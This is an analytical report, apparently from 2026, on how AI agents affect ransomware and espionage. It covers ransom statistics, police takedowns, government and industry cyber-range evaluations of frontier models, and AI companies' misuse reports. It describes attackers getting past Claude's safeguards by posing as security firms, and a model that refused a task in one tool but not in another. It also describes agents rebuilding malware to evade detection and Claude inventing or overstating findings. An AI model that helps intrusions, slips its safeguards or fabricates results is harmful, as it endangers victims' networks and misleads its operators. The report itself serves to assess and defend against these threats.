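The latest row comes from Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). A few very large payments, some from law firms, raised the average in the second quarter while the median halved. Coveware's medians are far higher than Chainalysis's, presumably because companies that hire a negotiator tend to be larger than the typical victim.

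Ransomware gangs claimed a record number of victims in the third quarter of 2026. The security firm Check Point counted 2,830 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*), the technology research site Comparitech counted 2,627 (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*), and the security firm GuidePoint counted 2,760. GuidePoint also published figures from its own negotiations (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*). It handled 29 cases, up from 18 a year earlier, but the share of clients that paid fell from 50% to just under 21%, while the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. These figures imply that the attackers earned about 11% less from 61% more cases, though only six clients paid, so one large ransom could have reversed the result.

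Surveys suggest that victims pay much more often. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) cites a worldwide rate of 54% from the security firm Proofpoint. Sophos (2026) found that 48% of victims with encrypted data had paid. But only 56% of the attacks in its survey led to encryption, so they made up about 27% of all victims surveyed, close to Coveware's rate. Sophos' figure has averaged roughly 50% over four years, so encrypting a company's files seems to be about as effective at getting payment as it used to be. The shift towards theft without encryption may explain much of the fall in Coveware's payment rate.

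### One gang's returns from mass theft

CL0P provides the clearest evidence that gaining access doesn't guarantee profit, because it has run five campaigns of mass theft and extortion, each through a zero-day in widely used software. The table's last column is calculated from Coveware's estimates.

| Software and year | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied payers |
|---|---|---|---|
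| Accellion, 2021 | over 100 | nearly 25% | about 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | nearly 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | several hundred | none recorded | – |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | hundreds | very low | – |

The MOVEit campaign reached about 20 times as many organisations as GoAnywhere had a few months earlier, but produced only two or three times as many payers. Many MOVEit victims could work out what CL0P had taken, so they had less reason to deal with the group. Most victims of the Oracle campaign couldn't work this out, and the stolen data were often sensitive. Coveware thinks many victims in that position would have paid in 2021. By 2025, however, companies had learned that paying gained them little.

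These estimates come only from cases Coveware handled, so they would exclude companies that paid without its help. Still, the pattern is hard to explain by a shortage of access.

### What limits spies

A spy agency can succeed without any payment from its victim, but only if someone understands what it stole. Suppose hackers copy 200,000 emails in a foreign language, and an analyst who reads that language can get through 400 a day. Reading them all would take the analyst 500 working days, or about two years. Keyword searches shorten the job, but they miss whatever the analyst didn't think to search for. AI translation and summaries could shorten it much more. Intelligence services don't publish how much of their stolen material goes unread, so outsiders can't tell how often reading time is the main limit.

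Stolen information can also lose its value before the intruders read it. A country's negotiating position, for example, is useful to the other side only until the two sides sign a deal. In such cases, doubling the speed at which intruders read stolen documents may help them more than doubling the number they steal.

Spies also have to consider what each operation might expose. One member of the Golden Gate Institute for AI's expert panel said that using a technique effectively reveals it and "stunts any future usage". The risk grows with the number of targets. If each use of a tool carries an independent chance p of discovery, and one discovery ruins the tool everywhere, then

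chance of losing the tool after n uses = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agency has a 5% chance of losing the tool each time it attacks a target, it has a 40% chance of losing it over 10 targets and a 92% chance over 50. An agency with a rare exploit therefore has a reason to leave most possible targets alone, even if it has enough staff to attack them all. Cheaper exploits would weaken that reason.

States also hold back for political reasons. They worry about their own vulnerability (the "glass house" problem), and the panel mentioned that threatening an attack is sometimes more effective than carrying it out. The institute expects less restraint in a hot war, when governments have less to fear from retaliation. Criminals have their own limits. One ransomware gang apologised after a partner attacked a children's hospital, and LockBit avoided Russian victims.

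### Do takedowns push attacks back down?

If police action has a thermostatic effect, gangs that carry out more attacks should attract more arrests and sanctions, which should then reduce the total number of attacks. LockBit is a good test because it was so large. It accounted for 25% of the victims listed on ransomware websites in 2023, while the next largest gang, ALPHV, accounted for 12%, according to Computer Weekly's *The LockBit takedown one year on*.

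In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners took over LockBit's websites in Operation Cronos. They found more than 1,000 keys for unlocking victims' files, SC Media UK's *LockBit Takedown* reports. Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* reports further sanctions and arrests that autumn, including the arrest of a suspected developer who was on holiday.

Ransom payments reported to FinCEN fell by a third, from about $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024. FinCEN links the fall to Cronos and to an American operation against ALPHV in December 2023. The number of reported incidents fell only 2%, from 1,512 to 1,476. But banks and other financial firms file these reports, nearly all of them about a completed or attempted payment, so the count mainly reflects how many victims paid, not how many were attacked. The median payment fell 11%, so most of the decline came from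 the largest ransoms.

LockBit itself didn't recover. Murray and colleagues cite average payouts to its partners that fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to $5,000 in 2025. Chainalysis's totals show that revenue from ransomware as a whole didn't rebound in 2025 either, so the effect on revenue may have lasted nearly two years. The booter seizures reduced attacks for six weeks at most.

Payment rates were already falling before Cronos, so the police operation can't explain the whole decline. Apart from seizing servers, the operation may have reduced revenue by revealing that LockBit had kept data it had been paid to delete. Coveware now cites this discovery to argue against paying any gang for deletion, an argument that still applies after a gang has rebuilt its website.

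The attacks themselves moved to other groups. Some analysts tracked as many as 85 active extortion groups in 2025. Davison (2026) reports in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* that the ten largest groups accounted for less than half of observed activity by the third quarter of 2026. In 2023, the top two alone had 37% of listed victims. Smaller groups are harder for the police to combat because removing one changes little.

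Operation Endgame, which police expanded in May 2025, targeted suppliers instead. It disrupted malware that several gangs used to get into networks, which should have reduced the amount of access for sale. Darkweb IQ, a firm that monitors criminal markets, counted 725 private offers of access in May and 1,127 in June. Offers then fell to 460 in November, but by January 2026 they had risen to 675, slightly more than the 646 of a year earlier. The fall could be a delayed effect of the operation, but Chainalysis, which published the counts, doesn't link the two.

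The number of victims didn't fall for long, if it fell at all. The security firm Bitdefender counted 4,641 attacks claimed by gangs in the first half of 2026, up from 4,381 in the first half of 2025, which was mostly before the operation (Inside IT, *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr*, 2026). Chainalysis thinks the year's police actions raised criminals' costs without drastically reducing attacks.

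### Is this the limit that binds?

Technical studies of AI and hacking mostly stop before any of these steps. The Golden Gate Institute for AI praises the Google DeepMind framework by Rodriguez and colleagues as far more detailed than its own work, but criticizes it for leaving out "softer" skills such as money laundering and for not considering how attackers and defenders adjust to each other. A study with these gaps could correctly predict that AI makes break-ins cheaper and still overestimate how much more money criminals will make.

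The omission doesn't prove that the missing steps are bottlenecks. For targeted phishing, the institute says only that it "depends" whether making money from an attack is a bottleneck. It doesn't consider cryptocurrency payments a bottleneck, and the size of the laundering market supports that view.

Some evidence also points against a fixed ceiling on M. Chainalysis found that ransom payments and claimed American victims both tended to rise in the 30 days after unusually large payments to access brokers. If gangs couldn't turn more break-ins into money, we would not expect ransoms to rise after they bought more access. The timing doesn't prove cause, since a gang may buy access because it has already planned a busy month. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a similar pattern at Akira, which attacked a record number of mid-sized companies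 in the summer of 2025. Such high-volume campaigns brought lower demands but an above-average payment rate.

For encryption, victims' refusal to pay works more like the share s than like a cap, because it reduces what each break-in earns but another break-in still earns something. In Coveware's cases from late 2025, 20% of victims paid and the average payment was $591,988, so each victim was worth about $118,000 to the attackers on average. According to Darkweb IQ, the average price of access to a network had fallen to $439 by early 2026. Even if a typical victim were worth only a fiftieth as much as Coveware's clients, that would be about $2,400, or five times the price of access. The cheapest access is often of little use, and the gang still has to pay for the work between buying access and collecting a ransom, which is the cost that AI could cut.

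## Which stages of an intrusion can AI agents carry out in tests?

Researchers measure how much of an intruder's work AI can do by having AI agents attack simulated networks. In early 2025, a Google model failed most of the short, separate hacking tasks it was given. By December 2026, OpenAI's best model was completing whole attacks on a hardened network at a median cost of $168 each. A ransomware gang still has to do this work after buying access. But most of the tests leave out things that stop real intruders, above all defenders who respond.

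### What each stage costs without AI

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their 2025 framework around the cost of an attack. They proposed tracking that cost with a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of goods. If AI makes an expensive stage of an attack cheap, the price of the basket falls.

The researchers chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware, denial of service and zero-day attacks, after analysing over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incident data. They searched Mandiant's records of past incidents for the stages of each type that required substantial resources, then surveyed ten offensive security experts at Google.

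The experts estimated the cost of repeating 13 high-impact attacks, such as the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the SolarWinds operation. They assumed a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
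| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

These shares limit how much AI can save by automating a single stage. If a stage makes up a share p of the total cost and AI makes it k times cheaper, then

new cost = old cost × (1 − p + p/k)

Making weaponization ten times cheaper would cut the cost of an average attack by about 32%. Making reconnaissance ten times cheaper as well would roughly halve it. To cut the cost by 90%, AI would have to help at nearly every stage, so a test of a complete attack is more informative than a test of one skill.

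The shares may not apply to ordinary crime. The team chose these 13 attacks because they did, or could have done, exceptional damage, and several needed custom-built malware. Weaponization probably accounts for a much smaller share when a gang reuses existing ransomware and buys access to networks. One case can also change the averages a lot, since removing SolarWinds lowers the share for actions on objectives from 18% to 11%.

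DeepMind then tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. Using up to 30 commands per challenge, the model solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded most often at operational security, which includes avoiding discovery (40%), and least often at exploiting vulnerabilities (6%). It often made simple syntax errors or kept trying small variations on something that had already failed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale, and that this model could not give them breakthrough capabilities.

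### From half an attack to a whole one

Those results were soon out of date. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an AISI range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. The attacker has to explore the network, steal logins, move between machines and finally copy data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

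Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on this range in early 2026, averaged 16 steps. In April, the company's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos soon finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer Mythos also solved a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

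When an attack has many steps, a small gain in reliability at each step can make a model finish much more often. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each step succeeds with the same independent chance q, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then q³². A model that finishes 3 times in 10 would need a q of about 96.3%, and one that finishes 6 times in 10 would need about 98.4%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so these figures are not estimates of their true reliability.

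More computing power also helped. AISI gave each attempt a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos's results were still improving near that limit. An attacker could therefore partly make up for the model's mistakes by paying for longer runs.

This progress has been faster than AISI estimated. AISI tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

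"The Last Ones" is an easy target in some ways. Its designers planted a route through the network, and the attacker starts with access. No defenders respond, and the attacker isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once someone had gained access. Such attacks still include much of the skilled work that staff at Conti and Black Basta did.

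### A network with no planted way in

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, was meant to be much harder. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with no deliberately planted attack route and a design that had been through a security review. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the range with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Three OpenAI models attempted the range.

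| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI said GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

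Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do on its ranges before. This means the designers' attempt to remove well-known weaknesses was not enough to stop the models.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this network, so it is clearly reliable there. If its true success rate were 78%, it would have only about a 5% chance of doing that. The runs don't show how many other networks it could take over.

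The $168 cost matters more for crime than the record time does. Adding it to the $439 average price of access gives about $600, well below the roughly $2,400 that even a low-value victim might yield. A gang would also have to pay for failed attempts, negotiation, laundering and obtaining a model that would do the work.

Attackers using the public models could have a much harder time than these tests suggest, because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and says the results don't reflect public use. OpenAI told reporters that it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards, and that it vets anyone who wants broader help with security work. Zero Energy doesn't address whether attackers can get around such safeguards.

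A configuration mistake also made the range easier than AISI had intended by giving the models extra access to internal systems at the start, though no logins. AISI treats this as equivalent to starting with a foothold. Automated security controls were running, but no security staff were watching. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search through.

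The lack of staff defending the test networks may be the most important difference from a real intrusion. In Mandiant's cases, victims' own staff typically take nine days to notice an intruder, and a 15-hour run would be over long before then. But when CISA tested a water utility, the utility's staff isolated infected computers within 20 minutes, and a team that fast would have many chances to interrupt a 15-hour attack.

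Some conditions made the test harder, such as the lack of internet access, and AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The next version of the test will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold, to measure breaking in separately from spreading.

### Evasion lags behind the other skills

Zero Energy gives a single result for a whole attack. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks performance down by skill and gives average success rates on 22 short challenges.

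| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

In DeepMind's test, avoiding discovery was among the model's best skills and exploiting vulnerabilities was its worst. On a later set of challenges, exploitation scores were higher than evasion scores. The two sets differ, so their scores are not directly comparable, but exploitation has clearly improved much more than evasion.

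If this gap carries over to real networks, AI will increase the number of attempts more than it increases s, the share that get past defenders. But the 52% average is rough, because it comes from so few challenges that one or two more could change it a lot. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once, and the two it never solved must have been in evasion, since it always succeeded at the other two skills.

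Short challenges are also a poor guide to complete attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on network attack challenges but failed every run on Zero Energy. Irregular's longer scenarios, which require planning and recovery from mistakes, distinguished GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol more clearly than the short challenges did. Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for Sol.

Irregular's largest test, FrontierCyber, uses real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges but none in the top category, "Elite". It did better on hard challenges (39%) than on medium ones (30%), so Irregular's predictions of difficulty do not precisely match how hard the challenges are for AI.

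While attempting these challenges, the model found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that could let an attacker run commands on the server. This is directly relevant to A, the supply of footholds. But an attacker would first need to connect to a vulnerable database, and well-run companies don't leave theirs open to the internet. Another zero-day, in a browser, worked only because the browser's sandbox, which confines malicious code, was disabled for the test. A real attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

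Irregular found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets, but AISI found that the same model beat a hardened network in every completed run. The results probably differ because Irregular and AISI use "hardened" to mean different things. FrontierCyber mostly tests whether the model can break one product. A company network contains many products, accounts and settings, and an intruder who already has a foothold needs only one combination that works. Securing each product well may therefore not be enough to secure the network.

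### How often agents get in from outside

AISI's ranges start inside the network, so they don't show whether an agent could break in by itself. In June 2026, *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues) tested breaking in and spreading through a network separately. In the first test, agents attacked 15 real web applications containing 110 flaws. In the second, they started from an entry point and tried to spread through eight simulated company networks.

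Breaking into a network looks harder for AI than spreading through it afterwards. The best of six systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in the company's coding tool Codex, exploited 16.1% of the web flaws and completed 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. Hints about the flaws' locations and the networks' layout raised these rates to 33.0% and 46.3%.

But an attacker doesn't need to find every flaw. Over three attempts, GPT-5.5 found 31 flaws across 12 of the 15 applications. Not every flaw gives a foothold, and the researchers had added about a third of the 110 flaws in the test themselves. Even so, finding something exploitable in 80% of the applications is much more worrying than 16.1% suggests.

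Inside the networks, the agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. They wasted time on machines with no weakness. In one case they took over a company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords that led to the next system. They also repeatedly set off honeypots, which are fake systems meant to catch intruders, and left warnings in the logs. But when antivirus software deleted an agent's malicious file, the agent could often alter the file and regain access.

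These agents had only two hours per task. With a much larger budget, GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 is also several months older than the Astra models. The June success rates are probably too low for today's best models, but nobody has published the same comparison for them.

### AI agents alongside human testers

Simulations can't show how an agent copes with the clutter of a real organisation. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten paid professionals look for flaws in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers built their own system, ARTEMIS, in which one AI model directs others. They scored everyone on the seriousness and difficulty of their findings.

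One version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It submitted 11 findings, nine of them valid, and cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the $60 for a professional. The $18 an hour cited in the study's summary was for a different version, which came seventh and had only 55% of its findings judged valid.

That comparison is already out of date. Dividing the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy by their median length gives about $11 an hour, which is less than the cheap version of ARTEMIS cost, even though Astra is a much more capable model. The tasks are too different to compare the quality of the work.

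ARTEMIS could investigate up to eight leads at once, while one of the professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. But ARTEMIS struggled with tasks that needed a graphical interface, and it missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found. The best professionals were also more likely to use a flaw to get deeper into the network, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found them all, which suggests it had more trouble recognising promising leads than exploiting them.

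The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Everyone also started with a student's account. The study therefore measures labour in a realistic setting but provides little evidence about detection. It also gives a reason for caution about safeguards, because Claude Code, a commercial coding tool, refused the task, while the same underlying model did not refuse when used through ARTEMIS.

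A newer study, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examines how much AI adds to a human attacker's work. The study paired 40 testers by experience and gave one member of each pair an AI assistant, which ran on a cheaper open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All the testers had eight hours to attack identical copies of a simulated network from outside.

| | Average valid findings | Reached the internal network |
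|---|---|---|
| Testers without AI | 5.6 | 3 of 20 |
| Testers with AI | 15.3 | 13 of 20 |
| AI agent alone (one run) | 22 | No |

All the testers got into the outer part of the network, so the main difference was how many got further. The agent working alone made more findings than the average tester in either group but never reached the internal network. It kept working on a website that had many flaws but offered no way further in. One tester started on the same website, saw that progress had stalled, and told the AI to try a different one, which led into the internal network.

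The testers still had to watch the AI closely. They intervened 1,131 times in total, or about once every eight or nine minutes each. Someone who has to give instructions that often can't supervise many intrusions at once, which is much the same problem that gg had at Black Basta. However, the DeepSeek model is weaker than the models that beat Zero Energy without human help.

AI also made the testers' methods of entry more alike. Of the 13 AI-assisted testers who got inside, 12 entered through the same application, so fixing that application might have stopped most of them. Two of the three testers who got in without AI used the network's gateway, a route that didn't work for anyone using AI. The highest individual score went to a tester without AI.

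The assisted testers made 505 attempts on systems that the rules had put off limits, compared with 8 by the others. A criminal has no such rules, but each stray attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the intrusion.

### Which limits the tests measure

In the formula, L is labour, A is access, and s depends on detection and network design. The tests cover these limits unevenly.

| Test | Where the attacker starts | Mainly measures | Mainly leaves out |
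|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Inside | L | A, detection, most of network design |
| Zero Energy | Inside, by mistake | L, network design | A, detection by staff |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Facing one product | A | Spreading through a network |
| Evasion challenges (Irregular) | A single task | Detection | L, A |
| Liu and colleagues | Outside or inside, depending on the task | A, L | Deception of employees |
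| Lin and colleagues | Inside, with a student's account | L | Detection |
| Yu and colleagues | Outside | L, A | A real organisation's defenders |

None of the tests measures M, because they all end before anyone has to collect a ransom or make use of stolen data.

The tests of gaining access also mostly cover software flaws, and attackers got in through such flaws in only about a third of Mandiant's cases in 2025. A simulated network has no help desk to deceive, for example. An agent that failed all of these tests could still be useful to a gang that gets access in other ways.

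Detection is the biggest gap, and one experiment suggests how much it could matter. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on simulated networks with and without AI defenders. Depending on the network, the attacker achieved 41–100% of its goals without defenders and 0–55% with them. In one military scenario, it took over all 16 machines when there were no defenders and none when there were.

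The team includes employees of companies that sell AI security tools and simulated networks, so they have an interest in this result. The defenders could also start strengthening the machines immediately, without having to detect an attack first. Most companies have no such defenders. Still, an attacker that took over every machine on an undefended network took over none when the network was defended, so a perfect score on a range without defenders doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed against a company that has them.

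## What has changed in real campaigns run with AI agents?

Companies that make AI models sometimes catch people using the models to break into networks, and publish what they find. Unlike most tests, these cases involve real organisations that may notice the attack. In the published cases, AI does much of the work that used to need skilled people, but people still choose the targets, check the results and try to collect the money. British officials have also seen more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and breach reports in Japan have risen sharply, although nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI.

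### The first campaign that AI mostly ran

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and considers Chinese and state-sponsored, was using the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five, about one attempt in six succeeded, although there may have been others Anthropic couldn't confirm.

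Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as exploring networks, finding flaws, testing stolen logins and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and gave approval before the AI exploited a flaw, used stolen logins to spread, or took data out of the network.

These approvals took little time. In one example, the AI spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its work. In another, the AI spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on the review. At those rates, one person could in principle supervise 18 to 30 such jobs at once. The testers in the study by Yu and colleagues had to step in far more often.

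But Claude also made extra work for the operators, who had to check everything it reported. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported logins that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Models have improved a lot since then, so the obstacle may now be smaller.

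People probably took over again after the break-ins. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. The AI seems to have replaced much of the human work of breaking in and taking a first batch of data.

Outsiders can't check most of this account because Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces other defenders could use to look for the same intruders. Anthropic did publish them for several of its 2026 cases.

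The 80–90% estimate is also hard to interpret because it depends on what counts as tactical work. Anthropic based it on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. In the two examples above, people account for about 3–5% of the hours, yet Anthropic puts their share of the total effort at 10–20%. They may have spent the rest of that effort choosing targets and checking false findings.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since its account ends by urging security teams to use AI for defence, which Anthropic sells. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on the evidence about AI-enabled hacking, warns that AI companies share such findings only when it suits them. But Anthropic also had to admit something that could hurt its sales, which is that the spies got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security firms.

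Even if every detail is right, the campaign is mainly evidence that AI can reduce the labour intrusions require. The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security-testing tools, and the code it wrote mostly connected those tools to Claude. The AI let a few operators use familiar methods against many organisations at once.

### Spies, extortionists and a lone activist

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which hackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models, so these cases don't show what attackers could do with the best AI available.

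| Group | Targets | Known successes | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Chinese state spies (2025) | About 30 | "A handful" | Chose targets, approved key steps |
| GTG-20006, Russian-linked spies | More than 20 | Stole email from at least 8 organisations | Made each targeting decision, refined the AI's instructions |
| GTG-50014, extortion affiliates | No total given | Several companies, and many of their customers | Set general goals, made extortion demands |
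| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking spies | About 50 | Three described | Developed tools, worked inside some Chinese networks |
| GTG-50029, a lone hacktivist | 42 | At least 14 | Chose targets, published stolen data |

The numbers don't give comparable success rates, because "target" means different things in different cases. For the Russian-linked group, it includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans.

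That group mainly targeted Ukrainian and European governments, military bodies and drone makers. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links it to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard. The attackers' AI agents monitored whether security products recognised their malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it was no longer recognised.

This could weaken one way that detection limits attackers. When defenders learn to recognise a tool, spies normally need time to replace it. If AI makes replacement almost effortless, defenders lose that advantage, and s, the share of intrusions that get through, should rise. Anthropic says only that this is so "at least in theory". The rebuilding defeats security products that look for known malicious files, but defenders can still detect a disguised file by what it does, and evasion was the weakest skill in Irregular's tests.

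AI also helped the group use what it stole, by extracting and organising hundreds of gigabytes of data. The group took a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, and within several days had worked out the system's design, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. If a spy agency is limited by the time it takes to read stolen data, this help may matter more than faster break-ins.

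The extortion cases show that defenders may have only hours to respond. The attackers were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. At one software company, they were stealing data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. At another victim, they used a single stolen key to gain full control of its cloud systems in about three hours.

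In Sophos' cases, data theft typically happened about three days into the attack. The comparison exaggerates the change, because Anthropic selected notable cases and some intruders were already this fast in 2025. Still, a three-hour theft would be over long before a typical victim's staff noticed anything.

One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into an online software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another case, an attacker took data from thousands of a supplier's customers. These numbers alone aren't evidence of AI's effect, since CL0P's MOVEit campaign had a similar reach before attackers had agents like these. The bigger change is that the attackers needed to know less. Anthropic found that they often didn't understand the systems they had entered. They gave the AI a general goal, such as retrieving data, and left the details to it.

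It's much less clear that the thefts made money. Anthropic doesn't report any ransom payments. The only payments from victims it mentions are bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000, which one attacker claimed to have collected from two companies. Even when an AI agent steals data in three hours, the victim still has little reason to pay for the attacker's silence.

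The Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, ran many agents in parallel, some of them while the operators were away. At least two members were undergraduates. One of them had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. For comparison, Charrier and colleagues attributed nine zero-days to criminals in all of 2025, though those were confirmed and already in use.

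The group used little of this capacity. Its agents searched for weaknesses in organisations around the world, but Anthropic found that its hands-on work was confined to victims in China. Anthropic describes only three organisations whose systems or data the group reached. One was a Southeast Asian government agency, which the group presumably reached through its automated work. As in the SolarWinds campaign, the attackers had more opportunities than they pursued. They may have lacked time, had little interest in the other targets, or feared attacking foreign governments directly.

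The hacktivist's campaign was on a similar scale, although one person ran it. In the spring of 2026, the hacktivist, a French speaker, used stolen access to Claude to run AI agents against European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers. The stolen data included party donor and member records. The hacktivist then built a search engine that let anyone look up, by name, people linked to the targeted political movement.

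A lone activist doesn't need a ransom, a buyer or a money launderer, so the difficulty of making money from an intrusion hardly matters. A shortage of skilled help is a much more serious obstacle for an activist working alone than for a gang with a payroll. AI may therefore increase politically motivated intrusions more than those done for profit, at least in percentage terms.

### Anthropic's two historical constraints

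Anthropic argues that "the supply of working offensive exploits" and "the supply of skilled operators" who can use them have historically limited cyber operations, and that AI is loosening both constraints. These correspond roughly to A and L in the formula.

Its cases better support the argument about skilled operators. Anthropic says none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique, and most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen logins or keys. A shortage of exploits can't have held those attackers back much. The hacktivist, however, used a previously undocumented flaw to get into at least four websites.

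The two constraints also leave out detection and the difficulty of getting paid. Anthropic comes closer to addressing payment when it discusses attackers' costs. It thinks AI reduces the skill and labour a campaign needs but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged, so some previously marginal targets become worth attacking. The same follows from Herley's argument about costs.

Nobody knows what these attackers would have achieved without AI. Anthropic judges that several of the campaigns would have needed teams of skilled people a year earlier. That is plausible, but there is no comparison group. The best controlled evidence is still the study by Yu and colleagues, in which testers with AI reached the internal network much more often than testers without it.

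### How 832 banned accounts used AI

A larger sample gives a better idea of what more ordinary attackers do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
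| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84% |
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

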